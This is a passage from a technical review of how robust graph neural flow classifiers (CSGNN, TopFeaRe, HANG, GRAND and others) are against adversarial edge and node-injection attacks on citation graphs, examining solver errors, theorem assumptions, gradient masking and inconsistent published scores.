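| Model | Cora, Metattack | Cora, Nettack | Cora, random | Citeseer, Metattack | Citeseer, Nettack | Citeseer, random |
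|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed graph | 70.3 | 81.9 | 77.2 | 70.2 | 82.2 | 71.3 |
| Evolving graph | 74.5 | 83.3 | 78.4 | 72.9 | 84.6 | 72.7 |

Updating the graph along with the features helps in all six cases, by 1.2 to 4.2 points. But under Metattack, most of CSGNN's gain over GCN comes from the version with a fixed graph, which accounts for 23 of the 27 points on Cora and 13 of the 16 on Citeseer.

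Other flows can also match CSGNN while keeping the graph fixed. With a quarter of the edges changed, FL-GRAND scored about two points higher than CSGNN on Cora but almost six points lower on Citeseer.

Eliasof and colleagues also tested CSGNN on attacks that Felix Mujkanovic and colleagues had designed in 2022 against eight particular defences, publishing the altered citation graphs as "unit tests". CSGNN beat the other models, but none of the attacks was designed around it, so the test measures how well it resists attacks made for other networks.

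### TopFeaRe, a dynamical model of the attacked graph

A different approach cleans the graph before any network uses it. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TopFeaRe*, describe the attack itself as a dynamical process and look for a stable equilibrium of the graph. Their model starts with a state x_i for each node, which changes according to

dx_i/dt = f(x_i) + Σ_j a_ij g(x_i, x_j).

The function f describes the node's own change, and g describes the influence of a neighbour. Time here measures the progress of the attack, whereas in CSGNN it measures depth in the network.

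A system with thousands of nodes is hard to analyse, so Fan and colleagues use a mean-field approximation. They replace the average over each node's neighbours with one average over the whole graph, in which nodes count in proportion to their degree. This is reasonable if well-connected nodes are neither more nor less likely to link to each other than they would be by chance. The degree correlation, which measures this tendency, lies between −0.09 and 0.04 on their five graphs.

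But low degree correlation doesn't make neighbours interchangeable, and the approximation discards the information about which papers cite each other.

The reduced model has a state r for the topology and a state q for the features:

dr/dt = −m r + γ_r q/(1 + γ_r q),
dq/dt = −c q + γ_q r/(1 + γ_q r).

This is the form with exponent 1, and the general version raises q and r on the right to a power. The fractions level off for large values, as in the Michaelis–Menten equation for the speed of enzyme reactions. The constant m is the average degree centrality, a measure of how well connected the nodes are, and c is the average feature difference between neighbours. The strength γ_r falls as nodes gain neighbours, and γ_q falls as their neighbours become less similar.

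Setting both rates to zero gives

r = (γ_rγ_q − mc) / (mγ_q(c + γ_r)),  q = (γ_rγ_q − mc) / (cγ_r(m + γ_q)).

The published solution has the wrong sign for c. A positive equilibrium exists only if γ_rγ_q > mc, and it is then asymptotically stable. Otherwise both states decay to zero, which Fan and colleagues interpret as the complete destruction of the graph.

For example, if m = c = 0.5 and γ_r = γ_q = 1, the equilibrium is r = q = 1. If an attack lowers both strengths to 0.6, the equilibrium moves to r = q = 0.33. Both equilibria are stable, so stability doesn't distinguish the clean graph from the attacked one. Stability means that r and q return to equilibrium when the constants are fixed, but an attack changes the constants. The equation also doesn't remove false edges or restore a prediction.

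CSGNN computes the flow to make its prediction, so a correct contraction theorem would limit how far the class scores move. The differential equation in TopFeaRe is a summary of the graph that no classifier computes. Both works change the edges and use the language of stability, but a theorem about one kind of dynamics doesn't apply to the other.

### Which edges TopFeaRe removes

Many graphs have the same values of m, c, γ_r and γ_q, so the reduced model can't identify individual false edges. Fan and colleagues rank pairs of nodes by a separate score that combines the overlap of their neighbourhoods, up to two steps away, with the cosine similarity of their features. The algorithm removes the edges with the lowest scores one by one, and restores an edge if its removal reduces the connection strength of either of its nodes.

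By the paper's definitions, the topological strengths of a node's edges always add up to 1. The feature strengths add up to the inverse of the average difference between the node and its neighbours, so removing a neighbour that differs more than average raises this sum. In effect, the algorithm permanently removes an edge only if the two nodes differ from each other more than each differs, on average, from its neighbours.

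The published algorithm never calculates the equilibrium and uses a preset ratio to determine when to stop, although Fan and colleagues criticise earlier defences for relying on preset ratios and thresholds. When they changed the degree correlation of Citeseer by removing edges, accuracy varied by less than two points at each attack level. They take this as support for the approximation, but one would expect the same result if the algorithm's edge removal didn't depend on the approximation.

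### Results with cleaned graphs

As a filter, TopFeaRe works well under Metattack. The table gives accuracy in percent on Citeseer before and after cleaning.

| Network | No attack | 5% changed | 15% changed | 25% changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 72.1 → 72.3 | 66.6 → 71.6 | 55.4 → 68.9 | 45.6 → 66.5 |
| GAT | 73.4 → 73.9 | 71.4 → 72.7 | 65.1 → 71.1 | 59.6 → 69.3 |
| HANG | 74.1 → 74.0 | 72.7 → 73.5 | 68.5 → 71.6 | 66.8 → 70.9 |
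| Mid-GCN | 74.5 → 74.7 | 72.4 → 73.1 | 65.8 → 66.3 | 63.1 → 63.5 |

These figures aren't directly comparable with CSGNN's, because GCN scored 56.9% in that study at the highest attack level and only 45.6% here.

HANG is the only graph neural flow in the comparison, and it lets only the features evolve. Cleaning raised its accuracy by 1.0 to 7.3 points, averaged over attacks on 5% to 25% of the edges. The smallest gain was on a graph of Amazon photo products and the largest was on Pubmed. GCN gained 4.5 to 18.8 points, so HANG already resists much of the damage that cleaning repairs.

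On Cora_ML, a larger version of Cora, a GCN with TopFeaRe kept 79.2% accuracy when Metattack changed a quarter of the edges. GCN-SVD, which replaces the adjacency matrix with a low-rank approximation, kept 62.8%, and GCN-Jaccard, which removes edges between nodes with few features in common, kept 59.2%. TopFeaRe's lead over the better of these two defenses was only 1.8 points under CE-PGD, which chooses edge changes by gradient, and 3.3 points under DICE, which removes edges within groups and adds edges between them.

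The Nettack test on Citeseer is weak evidence about robustness. Five changes per target lowered the accuracy of an undefended GCN only from 83.4% to 83.0%, and TopFeaRe's lead over that GCN was larger without the attack than with it.

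## Do the guarantees hold for real solvers, integration times and attacks?

Most theorems about graph neural flows are about the exact solution of a differential equation, and they often assume fixed weights and a small disturbance. In the experiments, the networks took a few large solver steps and computed their attention weights from the node features, and attackers could increase the number of edges in a graph by a fifth. The table compares each theorem's assumptions with the tested models.

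| Theorem | Main assumptions | Does the tested model meet them? |
|---|---|---|
| Changed edges move heat flow only slightly | Constant Laplacian, very small change, no isolated nodes | The Laplacian is constant, but one edge is already a change of size 1, and injected nodes start out isolated |
| Nonlinear GRAND is stable | Attention sums to 1 in every row and column | No, only in every row |
| Linear GRAND is stable | Constant weights, connected graph | Weights are constant during the flow, but altered features change them; Cora is not connected |
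| HANG conserves energy and keeps features bounded | Exact solution, energy that grows without limit | No, it takes Euler steps of length 1, and tanh limits the energy |
| HANG-quad is Lyapunov stable | Exact solution, start close to an equilibrium | No, momentum starts equal to position |
| Fractional flows have tighter bounds | Lipschitz constant below 1, large T, small change | Generally not for F-GRAND or F-GraphCON |
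| Lyapunov-constrained features decay to zero | Exact solution | Not ensured with large steps |
| CSGNN's edge update is contractive | Small step, suitable weights | Only if the weights meet the corrected condition |

Some of these failures are harmless. Linear GRAND is stable on Cora even though the graph has separate parts, because each part is stable on its own. CSGNN's theorem has the advantage of describing the layers the computer actually runs.

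### Three Euler steps

Zhao and colleagues ran HANG in three Euler steps of length 1, which can destroy energy conservation. For a weight on a spring, with H = ½p² + ½q², an Euler step of length h gives

q_new = q + hp,  p_new = p − hq.

Squaring and adding these shows that the energy grows by a factor of 1 + h² at each step. With h = 1 it doubles every step, so by T = 3 it is eight times its starting value. The distance between any two states grows 2.8-fold, although the exact flow never changes it. Shorter steps reduce the growth, but even with h = 0.1 the energy grows by 35% by T = 3, and limiting the growth to 3% takes 300 steps.

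Other solvers do much better on the spring:

- **Symplectic Euler** updates the momentum first, then uses the new momentum to update the position.
- **RK4**, a Runge–Kutta method, combines four evaluations of the vector field in each step.
- **Implicit Euler** evaluates the vector field at the new state, X(k+1) = X(k) + hF(X(k+1)), so it has to solve an equation for X(k+1).
- **The implicit midpoint method** evaluates the field halfway between the old state and the new one.

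The table shows the result of three steps of length 1 from q = 1, p = 0.

| Solver | Position at T = 3 | Energy relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| Exact solution | −0.99 | 1 |
| Euler | −2.00 | 8 |
| Symplectic Euler | −1.00 | 1 |
| RK4 | −0.97 | 0.96 |
| Implicit Euler | −0.25 | 0.125 |
| Implicit midpoint | −0.94 | 1 |

For the spring, symplectic Euler conserves ½(q² + p² − hqp) instead of H, although Zhao and colleagues call the method inherently energy-conserving. In the example, H doubles by the second step and returns to its starting value at the third. H stays bounded as long as h is below 2. This simple form of the method also requires an energy that is the sum of a function of q and a function of p. HANG's first graph convolution mixes q and p, so a symplectic step would require solving an equation for the new momentum.

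HANG's energy function has a different shape from the spring's, so its energy need not grow eightfold. An Euler step can never lower a convex H, but the tanh in HANG generally makes H non-convex, so the energy can drift in either direction. Zhao and colleagues plot the lengths of feature vectors over time but not H, so the size of the drift is unknown.

Contraction can fail for the same reason. For a flow with Lipschitz constant L and contraction constant μ, the gap E between two inputs satisfies

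‖E(k+1)‖² ≤ (1 + 2hμ + h²L²) ‖E(k)‖²

after an Euler step. This ensures that the gap doesn't grow only if μ is negative and h is at most 2|μ|/L². The spring has μ = 0 and L = 1, and its gap grows exactly as fast as the bound allows. Implicit Euler instead gives

‖E(k+1)‖ ≤ ‖E(k)‖ / (1 − hμ),

so if μ is zero or negative, the gap never grows, whatever the step size. The price is an equation that links the features of all nodes and has to be solved at every step.

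A designer who keeps an explicit solver can add its error to the guarantee. If the solver's output is within δ of the exact solution for every input, two computed outputs are at most 2δ farther apart than the exact ones. For the spring with three Euler steps, δ is 2.1 times the length of the starting state, so this correction is too large to be useful.

### Step sizes for diffusion

Diffusion allows larger steps. With h = 1, an Euler step of GRAND is X(k+1) = A(X(k)) X(k), so the model that Zhao and colleagues tested averages over neighbours three times. For any h up to 1, each new feature vector is a weighted average of old ones. So if the weights are constant, the earlier guarantee that no node's perturbation exceeds the largest initial one still holds. Without self-loops, the guarantee fails for h > 1.

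For heat flow, dX/dt = −LX with graph Laplacian L, one can follow each eigenvector separately. An Euler step multiplies a pattern with eigenvalue λ by 1 − hλ, while the exact flow multiplies it by exp(−hλ). No pattern grows if

h ≤ 2/λ_max,

where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue. The normalised Laplacian has no eigenvalue above 2, so h = 1 is always permitted. With Cora's unnormalised Laplacian, the step must stay below 0.012, as in CSGNN.

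A permitted step size can still give a very different answer from the exact flow. Suppose two papers cite only each other and have the features 1 and −1. Exact heat flow with the normalised Laplacian brings them to 0.0025 and −0.0025 by t = 3. With h = 1, each step multiplies the features by −1, because this pattern has eigenvalue 2. The two values therefore swap at every step and never shrink, and after three steps both have the wrong sign.

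The same example explains a condition in the theorem on linear GRAND. Zhao and colleagues require an aperiodic graph for asymptotic stability when the perturbation leaves the sum of each feature unchanged. The continuous flow converges on any strongly connected graph, even if it is periodic, but their proof uses the limit of the matrix powers Aᵏ, which describe repeated averaging and converge only if the graph is aperiodic.

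Adding more decay can make the solver unstable. In the version (A − αI)X with α above 1, all features converge to zero by the theorem. But with α = 2 and h = 1, each Euler step multiplies the pattern (1, −1) by −2, so it grows eightfold in three steps. Over the same time, the exact flow shrinks it to about 0.0001 of its size. For symmetric weights, h ≤ 2/(1 + α) prevents this growth.

Fractional flows need even shorter steps. For the pattern with eigenvalue 2, the simple fractional solver at β = 0.5 is stable only for steps up to about h = 0.34, compared with h = 1 for the ordinary flow. In the earlier Lyapunov projection example, where a step of length 1 raised V from 1 to 4.25, V falls only if the step is shorter than 0.24. Chu and colleagues used steps of length 1 in their timing test.

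### Does the solver change the measured robustness?

Zhao and colleagues compared solvers on Citeseer for the other flows as well as for HANG, whose accuracy hardly changed between solvers. The table shows accuracy in percent under the black-box PGD injection attack, unless otherwise noted.

| Solver | HANG | GraphCON | GRAND | GraphBel | GraphBel, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euler | 72.3 | 40.6 | 36.7 | 55.7 | 69.6 |
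| Symplectic Euler | 70.6 | 40.9 | 39.7 | 49.1 | 69.9 |
| RK4 | 71.9 | 41.3 | 41.2 | 41.5 | 74.5 |
| dopri5 | 73.6 | 42.2 | 40.5 | 40.1 | 74.6 |

They conclude that performance under attack is fairly consistent across solvers, which is true of HANG but not of GraphBel. The two solvers more accurate than Euler raise GraphBel's accuracy on the clean graph by about five points but lower its accuracy under PGD by 14 to 16 points. The version closest to the differential equation is therefore the least robust here, so the theory of Beltrami flow can't explain why the Euler version is more robust.

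Which solver does better depends on the attack. Under TDGIA, GraphBel scored 34.2% with Euler's method and 40.6% with dopri5. Under MetaGIA, GRAND and GraphCON scored about four to six points higher with Euler's method than with the other solvers. Some of these averages are uncertain. For example, GraphBel's results with Euler's method under PGD have a standard deviation of 5.4 points.

A crude solver need not reduce clean accuracy much, possibly because the weights adapt to the solver's steps during training. A network trained with three Euler steps learns to classify with those steps. If they approximate the flow poorly, it is still a good three-layer network, but theorems about the exact flow don't apply to it. The solver can also affect how well an attacker's gradients work, which matters for attacks on the model itself.

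### Convergence takes time

Asymptotic stability describes the features as t → ∞, but the flow stops at T. Suppose a perturbation decays at rate r and the difference between two classes at rate s. The size of the perturbation relative to the class difference then changes as

exp((s − r)T).

The theorem guarantees that r and s are positive, but the flow improves robustness only if r is greater than s. In diffusion, patterns decay slowly when neighbours have similar features, so the differences between classes decay slowly when papers mostly cite others in their own subject. A random disturbance at a single node usually decays faster than these differences, but an attacker can choose one that decays just as slowly.

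Running the flow longer doesn't solve this because it also shrinks the differences between classes. In the earlier example, the difference between two classes decays at a rate of 0.4, and so does a perturbation with the same pattern. Both retain 30% of their initial size at T = 3 and 1% at T = 11.5.

A trained readout can magnify the remaining difference between classes, and linear GRAND with 256 layers still classified most of Cora's nodes correctly. But the readout magnifies the remaining perturbation by the same factor.

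The Lyapunov bound √K exp(−cT/2), where K and c are the constants that limit the size and decay of the Lyapunov function, also becomes useful only when T is large enough. It allows features to grow until T = ln(K)/c, which is 4.6 for K = 10 and c = 0.5. Zhao and colleagues report that HANG's performance hardly depends on T. This makes it less likely that T = 3 was a lucky choice, but it doesn't support an argument about infinite time, since HANG isn't designed to converge.

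### Attention is normalised in one direction

GRAND normalises its attention matrix only by row, so the matrix isn't doubly stochastic. Kang and colleagues and Chu and colleagues write it the same way. A column sum is the total attention a node receives from others, and for a much-cited paper in a citation graph it can be far more than 1.

On some graphs, no choice of weights would meet the condition. If two nodes share their only neighbour and there are no self-loops, both must give that neighbour a weight of 1, so its column sums to at least 2. Zhao and colleagues refer to Sinkformers, a 2022 transformer design with doubly stochastic attention. Such attention would work on this kind of graph only if nodes could also attend to themselves.

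Uneven attention matters less if we measure the perturbation at each node separately. In the earlier example of a hub with 99 neighbours, a perturbation of length 1 at the hub eventually grows to a total length of 5. The contraction constant for the total length is about 4.0, so the exponential bound at T = 3 allows 175,000-fold growth. But the largest change at any single node never exceeds the initial perturbation. The per-node measure is also more relevant, because a node's prediction depends only on that node's features. However, this guarantee holds only while the attention weights stay constant.

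### How large were the injection attacks?

The earlier figure of 1,200 new edges on Cora assumes that the limit of 20 edges applies to each of the 60 injected nodes, although a reader could take the 20 in the published tables as the total. Zhao and colleagues follow Chen and colleagues, who limit the number of edges at each injected node and require at least one. Twenty edges in total could reach at most 40 of the 60 nodes, so the limit must apply to each node.

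The test set contains about 540 papers. If all the new edges connect to them, each test paper gets an average of 2.2 false neighbours on top of about four real ones, so the attack on the test papers is large.

These tests are also inductive, so the network doesn't see the test nodes during training. The field therefore differs between the training and test graphs even without an attack, and a contraction constant measured during training might not hold for the clean test graph.

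### Injected nodes as formerly isolated nodes

Adding the attacker's nodes to the clean graph as isolated nodes makes the two states comparable. An isolated node affects no other node, so it can have the features the attacker chose without changing any prediction. Both flows then start from the same features, so the initial gap E(0) is zero. The whole attack appears as a change in the vector field, which is η in the earlier bounds.

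That change isn't small, whereas the heat-flow theorem by Song and colleagues describes a change that approaches zero. If the attacker uses all 1,200 edges to connect new nodes to old ones, the spectral norm of the change in the adjacency matrix ranges from 4.5, when every edge leads to a different old node, to 34.6, when all 60 new nodes attach to the same 20 old nodes.

Their theorem also requires every node to have a neighbour, and this condition is more than a technicality. Let a new node have a single edge of weight w to an old node whose existing edges have total weight d. Normalisation gives the new edge the weight

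w / √(w(d + w)) = √(w / (d + w)).

For small w, the effect on the old node is proportional to √w instead of w. With d = 1, an edge of weight 0.0001 has a normalised weight of 0.01, which is 100 times as large. So the theorem's conclusion that the features change in proportion to the size of the attack is false for injected nodes.

Normalisation also gives new nodes with few edges a strong influence on their neighbours. If an old node has four neighbours, its edge to a new node has a weight of 0.45 when that is the new node's only edge, and 0.10 when the new node has 20 edges. This may partly explain why heat flow failed in the tests by Song and colleagues, where each injected node had about one edge.

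For linear GRAND, one can derive a better bound. An injection leaves the features of the old nodes unchanged, so their attention scores for one another stay the same. The softmax only scales the genuine weights down to make room for the new ones. Let s be the largest share of attention that any old node gives to injected nodes. Let D be the largest distance, at any time, between an injected node's features and the clean average of a neighbourhood it attaches to. No old node then moves by more than

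D(1 − exp(−sT)).

With three Euler steps of length 1, the factor in brackets becomes 1 − (1 − s)³. If a node has four genuine neighbours and one false one, all with equal weight, s is 0.2. The node can move by up to 45% of D in the exact flow and 49% with the Euler solver.

This bound covers any number of injected nodes, but the attacker can influence both s and D. A new node with a higher attention score gets a larger share. If the four genuine neighbours have scores of 0 and the new node has a score of 3, s rises to 0.83 and the exact bound to 92% of D.

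The limit on injected features restricts D only weakly, because Chen and colleagues apply it to each entry and not to the length of the vector. If the 1,433 word entries are zeros and ones, an attacker can set them all to 1 to get a vector of length 37.9, compared with 4.5 for a genuine paper with 20 of these words.

### Poisoning and the layers outside the flow

Poisoning also changes the learned weights, which theorems about a trained flow don't cover. Let f_θ(G) be the output for graph G of a network with weights θ. If training on the altered graph G′ gives the weights θ′, the change in the output is

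[f_θ′(G′) − f_θ(G′)] + [f_θ(G′) − f_θ(G)].

A theorem about the flow can bound the second bracket. The first bracket compares two differently trained networks on the same graph, and it can be large even if both flows are contractive. For example, two networks may have identical flows but readouts with opposite signs, so their predictions differ at every node.

Bounding the first bracket requires showing that training is stable. This is possible when the training loss is strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. A small change in the gradient of the loss then moves the best weights only slightly. Training only a linear readout with a suitable penalty on large weights can meet this condition, but training the encoder, attention and flow together generally doesn't.

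The experiments therefore do not test the case that classical stability theory describes best, an attack on the features of existing nodes after training. Both Zhao and colleagues and Chu and colleagues attack trained models by injecting nodes, and use modification attacks only for poisoning, which takes place before training. Zhao and colleagues say their Nettack test alters only features, but it too does so before training. Song and colleagues altered the features of existing nodes, but at random.

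Even for that kind of attack, a guarantee also has to account for the encoder and the readout. Suppose the flow never increases distances, the encoder stretches vectors by a factor of up to 5, and the readout turns a feature change of size 1 into a change of up to 2 in the margin between two classes. A prediction with a margin of 1 is then safe against changes of up to 0.1 in the raw features. The smallest possible edit to a paper's zero-one vector, such as adding one word, is a change of 1, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

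## Would the measured robustness survive an attacker who targets the model itself?

The theorems rarely cover the attacks used in the experiments, so the evidence that graph neural flows are robust is mainly their measured accuracy under attack. But accuracy under one attack is only an upper limit on robustness, because a better attacker might have found a more harmful graph. Most published scores come from black-box attacks, in which the attacker optimised the injected nodes on a substitute GCN rather than on the flow itself.

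### Attacks made for a different network

A GCN weights a node's neighbours independently of their features, so an injected node does most harm when its features are as extreme as the rules allow. A flow can instead give less weight to neighbours whose features are far from the node's own. Suppose a paper has the feature 1, an injected neighbour can take any value from −10 to 10, and the flow gives a neighbour at distance d the weight exp(−d/2). The neighbour's pull is then d·exp(−d/2). An attack optimised on the GCN would set the injected feature to −10, where the pull in the flow is only 0.045. An attacker who knows the flow would choose −1, where the pull is 0.74, about 16 times as strong.

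The published scores show the same effect. Zhao and colleagues and Chu and colleagues ran PGD and TDGIA on Cora against both the substitute and the model itself, with the same budget. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost when the attacker switched to the model itself.

| Model | Extra loss, PGD | Extra loss, TDGIA |
|---|---|---|
| GAT | 7.3 | 34.6 |
| GRAND | 3.6 | 27.1 |
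| HANG | 10.7 | 15.2 |
| HANG-quad | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| FL-GRAND | 8.5 | 21.4 |
| FL-GraphBel | 23.2 | 14.3 |
| FL-GraphCON | 21.3 | 22.6 |

These losses are large enough to reverse rankings. FL-GraphBel is four points more accurate than HANG under black-box PGD but eight points less accurate under white-box PGD, so a black-box comparison can't show which of the two is more robust.

Adversarial training can further widen the gap between white-box and black-box results. On Pubmed, the GAT that Zhao and colleagues trained on PGD examples scored 44.4% under white-box MetaGIA and 81.9% under the black-box version.

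### When the direct attack fails too

HANG-quad stays almost as robust when the attacker switches to targeting the model itself. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that Lyapunov stability is valuable. Gradient masking could also explain the result, meaning that harmful inputs exist but the attacker doesn't find them by following the gradients.

A saturating function such as tanh can mask gradients. If an injected feature gives a tanh an input of 10, single-precision arithmetic rounds the output to exactly 1. The computed gradient is then exactly zero, so a gradient-based attack stops changing that feature, even though moving it back towards zero might change the prediction. HANG's energy function contains a tanh, but nobody has shown that it saturates during these attacks.

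A white-box attacker can always submit the graph that a black-box attacker would have used, so the best white-box attack must do at least as much damage. But on Citeseer under TDGIA, FL-GraphBel scored 75.6% in the white-box test and only 72.2% in the black-box test. The two tests may have used separately trained copies of the model, but the difference is more than four times either standard deviation. The white-box attack almost certainly missed harmful graphs that the cruder black-box attack found. IL-GraphBel shows the same pattern, with 75.4% and 71.7%.

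The evidence on HANG-quad is less clear. Its white-box score under PGD on Citeseer is 1.1 points above its black-box score, a difference within the usual variation between runs. It collapses under some larger black-box attacks, so harmful graphs exist at those budgets, but Zhao and colleagues ran no white-box tests there. They also left HANG-quad out of their white-box MetaGIA test, although MetaGIA was one of the attacks that had made it collapse.

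HANG's results are easier to interpret because the attack partly worked. Its accuracy falls by 10 to 15 points on Cora and by 13 to 17 points on Pubmed when the attacker uses the model's gradients, so at least some of those gradients must be useful to the attacker. The remaining accuracy is still only an upper limit on HANG's worst-case accuracy, since a stronger attack could lower it further.

### Two warnings from earlier defences

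Researchers had already seen a stable differential equation produce misleading robustness scores. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized Neural ODE Might Be from Obfuscated Gradients*, built an image classifier whose flow uses skew-symmetric matrices, the same kind of matrix that makes Hamilton's equations conserve energy. One version reached 62.4% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training, while a comparable network with adversarial training reached 45.2%.

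Huang and colleagues then traced the cause largely to the solver. Their adaptive solver, dopri5, disturbed the gradients that PGD relies on. An attack with a more dependable gradient and another that used no gradients both succeeded. Zhao and colleagues cite this work in a list of neural differential equation models. Their main tests use three fixed Euler steps, so this mechanism can't explain HANG's scores, but other mechanisms could.

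*Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic et al., 2022) re-examined seven popular defences and an undefended GCN. Earlier evaluations had mostly used attacks that took no account of the defence. Mujkanovic and colleagues used adaptive attacks, which are designed around how each defence works. They changed edges both before and after training, and attacked whole test sets as well as single nodes.

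Most of the seven defences were no better than the plain GCN, or only slightly better. On Cora ML, the low-rank defence GCN-SVD fell to 24% accuracy in one setting and 9% in another. The seven included GNNGuard, Pro-GNN and RGCN, which the papers on graph flows compare with their own models or combine with them. Beating these defences under a standard attack is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than it seems. So are GNNGuard's high scores in the tests by Song and colleagues, which also used standard attacks.

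Both studies predate HANG and the fractional and Lyapunov-constrained flows. Of the later works, *Resilient Graph Neural Networks* tested its model on the altered graphs that Mujkanovic and colleagues published, but those graphs target other defences. In their 2026 tests, Chu and colleagues attacked the flows directly with PGD and TDGIA, but did not adapt either attack to the Lyapunov projection. Direct white-box attacks are an improvement on transferred ones, but they fall short of the standard set in 2022.

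### Which checks the flow papers made

Several checks help to tell real robustness from masking. The table shows which of them three of the papers report.

| Check | GraphBel (2022) | HANG (2023) | Lyapunov flows (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attack on the model | SPEIT and TDGIA, three graphs | PGD and TDGIA, four graphs | PGD and TDGIA, two graphs |
| Attack designed around the defence | None | None | None |
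| Larger injection budgets | Black-box only | Black-box only | Black-box only |
| Search without gradients | None | None | None |
| Several solvers | Black-box only | Black-box only | None |
| Test of the gradients through the solver | None | None | None |

Kang and colleagues, in their 2024 tests of fractional flows, reported white-box results for one graph.

An effective attack should reduce accuracy further as its budget grows. But when Song and colleagues quadrupled the number of injected nodes and edges on Pubmed, GraphBel's accuracy under SPEIT rose slightly, from 86.7% to 87.5%. They conclude that the size of the attack hardly matters. The rise is also consistent with an attack that uses its extra budget poorly.

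A larger attack budget may also fail to test HANG harder, because the attack is optimised on a substitute GCN. Under PGD on Cora, with 100 injected nodes of up to 60 edges each, the GCN scored 31.2% in every run, which suggests that it put all papers in one class. An attack optimised on that GCN can do little more to lower its accuracy, so doubling the budget adds many edges, but not necessarily edges that would hurt HANG. The same doubt applies to Citeseer, where HANG kept 71.5% accuracy under MetaGIA with 230 new nodes of up to 150 edges each, which can add seven times as many edges as the graph has.

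But accuracy doesn't always have to fall to chance. Injected nodes leave the words in existing papers unchanged, so a network that ignores citations keeps its clean accuracy under any injection budget. An injection test should use that network's accuracy as its floor, but none of the three papers includes such a network. Without this comparison, we can't tell whether HANG-quad resists false citations or hardly uses citations.

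An attacker who can change every paper's features without limit should be able to reduce a model's accuracy to chance. Song and colleagues came close to this in a black-box test that altered 80% of the nodes and edges. With feature changes of up to 10, far outside the normal range of the data, GraphBel's accuracy fell to 37.2%. Always predicting the largest class would score about 36% on the test papers.

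An attacker can also search without gradients, by changing features or edges, observing the class scores and keeping the changes that help. This is slow on large graphs, but gradient masking can't stop it. If such a search beats PGD with the same budget, the gradients PGD used were misleading.

Song and colleagues compared three solvers for GraphBel, and Zhao and colleagues compared four for their flows. Both used black-box attacks, whose gradients come from the GCN and don't pass through the flow's solver. These comparisons can show whether a solver changes the prediction on a given altered graph, but they can't detect the kind of masking that Huang and colleagues found.

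The attacker needs the exact gradient of the steps the solver actually takes. Some software instead computes gradients by solving a second differential equation backwards in time. With steps of length 1, this gradient can differ from that of the network that makes the prediction. HANG's vector field is already a gradient, so the attacker also needs second derivatives of the energy. Similarly, the Lyapunov projection contains the gradient of V, so attacking it requires second derivatives of V. If the code drops these terms, the attack runs without an error message but follows the wrong direction. One can check for this by changing a feature slightly and comparing the resulting change in the loss with the computed gradient.

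### Scores that disagree between papers

The 2023 and 2026 papers both test GraphBel on the citation graphs with the same named attacks and budgets, but their black-box results differ widely.

| Graph, attack | Zhao and colleagues, 2023 | Chu and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cora, none | 86.1 | 79.1 |
| Cora, PGD | 40.0 | 63.9 |
| Cora, TDGIA | 39.1 | 53.2 |
| Citeseer, PGD | 55.7 | 47.7 |
| Citeseer, TDGIA | 34.2 | 47.9 |
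| Pubmed, none | 87.0 | 88.2 |
| Pubmed, PGD | 46.1 | 67.8 |

The 24-point difference under PGD on Cora is ten times FL-GRAND's lead over HANG in the same test. Random variation can't explain it, since the standard deviations are 0.7 and 3.9 points. The choice of test nodes probably can't either. Chu and colleagues remove the 5% of nodes with the fewest neighbours and the 5% with the most. Zhao and colleagues appear to use the same filter, since the split they use covers only 90% of the nodes.

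The model's settings are a more likely cause of the disagreement. The lower clean accuracy on Cora in 2026 suggests a differently configured network, and changing only the solver shifted GraphBel's accuracy under PGD on Citeseer by about 15 points. The 2026 scores for GraphBel on Cora match those Kang and colleagues published in 2024, so the disagreement probably dates from then.

Other discrepancies look like copying errors. In the 2026 white-box table, GraphCON scores 35.83% under PGD and 33.05% under TDGIA on Cora. These match the GCN's 2023 scores, including the standard deviations. GraphCON's own 2023 scores were 42.09% and 19.01%. With those values, IL-GraphCON's improvement over GraphCON shrinks from 18 to 11 points under PGD but grows from 22 to 36 points under TDGIA, so the apparent error doesn't consistently favour the new model.

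The clean scores in that part of the table seem to be listed for the wrong models as well. The 88.31% listed for HANG is the GCN's score from 2023, and the 87.13% listed for FL-GraphCON with adversarial training is HANG's.

GRAND's clean accuracy on Cora is 82.24% in the 2026 black-box table, with the same standard deviation as in the poisoning table, which uses a different split. Kang and colleagues had reported 85.9% for GRAND in the injection setting. If 85.9% is correct, FL-GRAND's gain on the clean graph is about three points instead of nearly seven.

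It is also unclear which graph the 2026 results for Computers describe. Chu and colleagues list it with 18,333 nodes, 81,894 edges and 15 classes, but the 2023 paper gives those figures for the co-author graph and lists Computers with 13,752 nodes, 245,861 edges and 10 classes. The listed budget of 300 injected nodes is also the one for the co-author graph, while Zhao and colleagues allowed 100 on Computers.

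Scores from 2022 are even harder to compare, because Song and colleagues used different test nodes, a smaller attack budget, and a revised Cora with 2,680 papers and 302 features per paper. Under white-box TDGIA, their GraphBel scored 52.6% in those tests and 15.5% in the 2023 tests.

### Tuning and shared authors

Zhao and colleagues also didn't keep GraphBel's original tuning. Song and colleagues had tuned the number of layers and used four on Cora, because smaller versions underfitted. Zhao and colleagues instead ran every flow with the same integration time and step size. This is a fair way to compare equations, but it doesn't show how well a competing flow performs at its best. Chu and colleagues added a second stage of training and an extra layer to their own models, but not to the original flows.

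Comparisons with other defences have a similar weakness. For the poisoning tests, Zhao and colleagues took the scores of Pro-GNN and competing methods from an earlier publication. The comparison is reasonable because the graphs were the same, but small differences in score could come from tuning.

Qiyu Kang and Kai Zhao co-wrote the 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2026 papers on graph flows under attack. Shared methods make tests easier to repeat, but they also let the same mistake pass from one paper to the next. Independent tests are rarer. In *TopFeaRe*, Fan and colleagues found that HANG withstood Metattack on Citeseer much better than a GCN did. This supports the claim that HANG resists poisoned graphs made for other networks, but it doesn't show whether HANG would resist an attack designed for it.

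### What a certificate would add

Attack experiments cannot rule out a stronger attack. A certificate proves that no change within a given attack budget can alter the prediction for a given node. Randomised smoothing, a common way to obtain a certificate, runs the network on many randomly altered copies of the input and predicts the class that the network outputs most often.

For attacks that add edges, the random step can delete each edge with probability p. If the attacker has added r edges, all of them disappear with probability pʳ. The remaining graph then has exactly the same distribution as a randomly thinned clean graph. In the worst case, the attacker wins every vote in which at least one false edge survives. The prediction is therefore safe if

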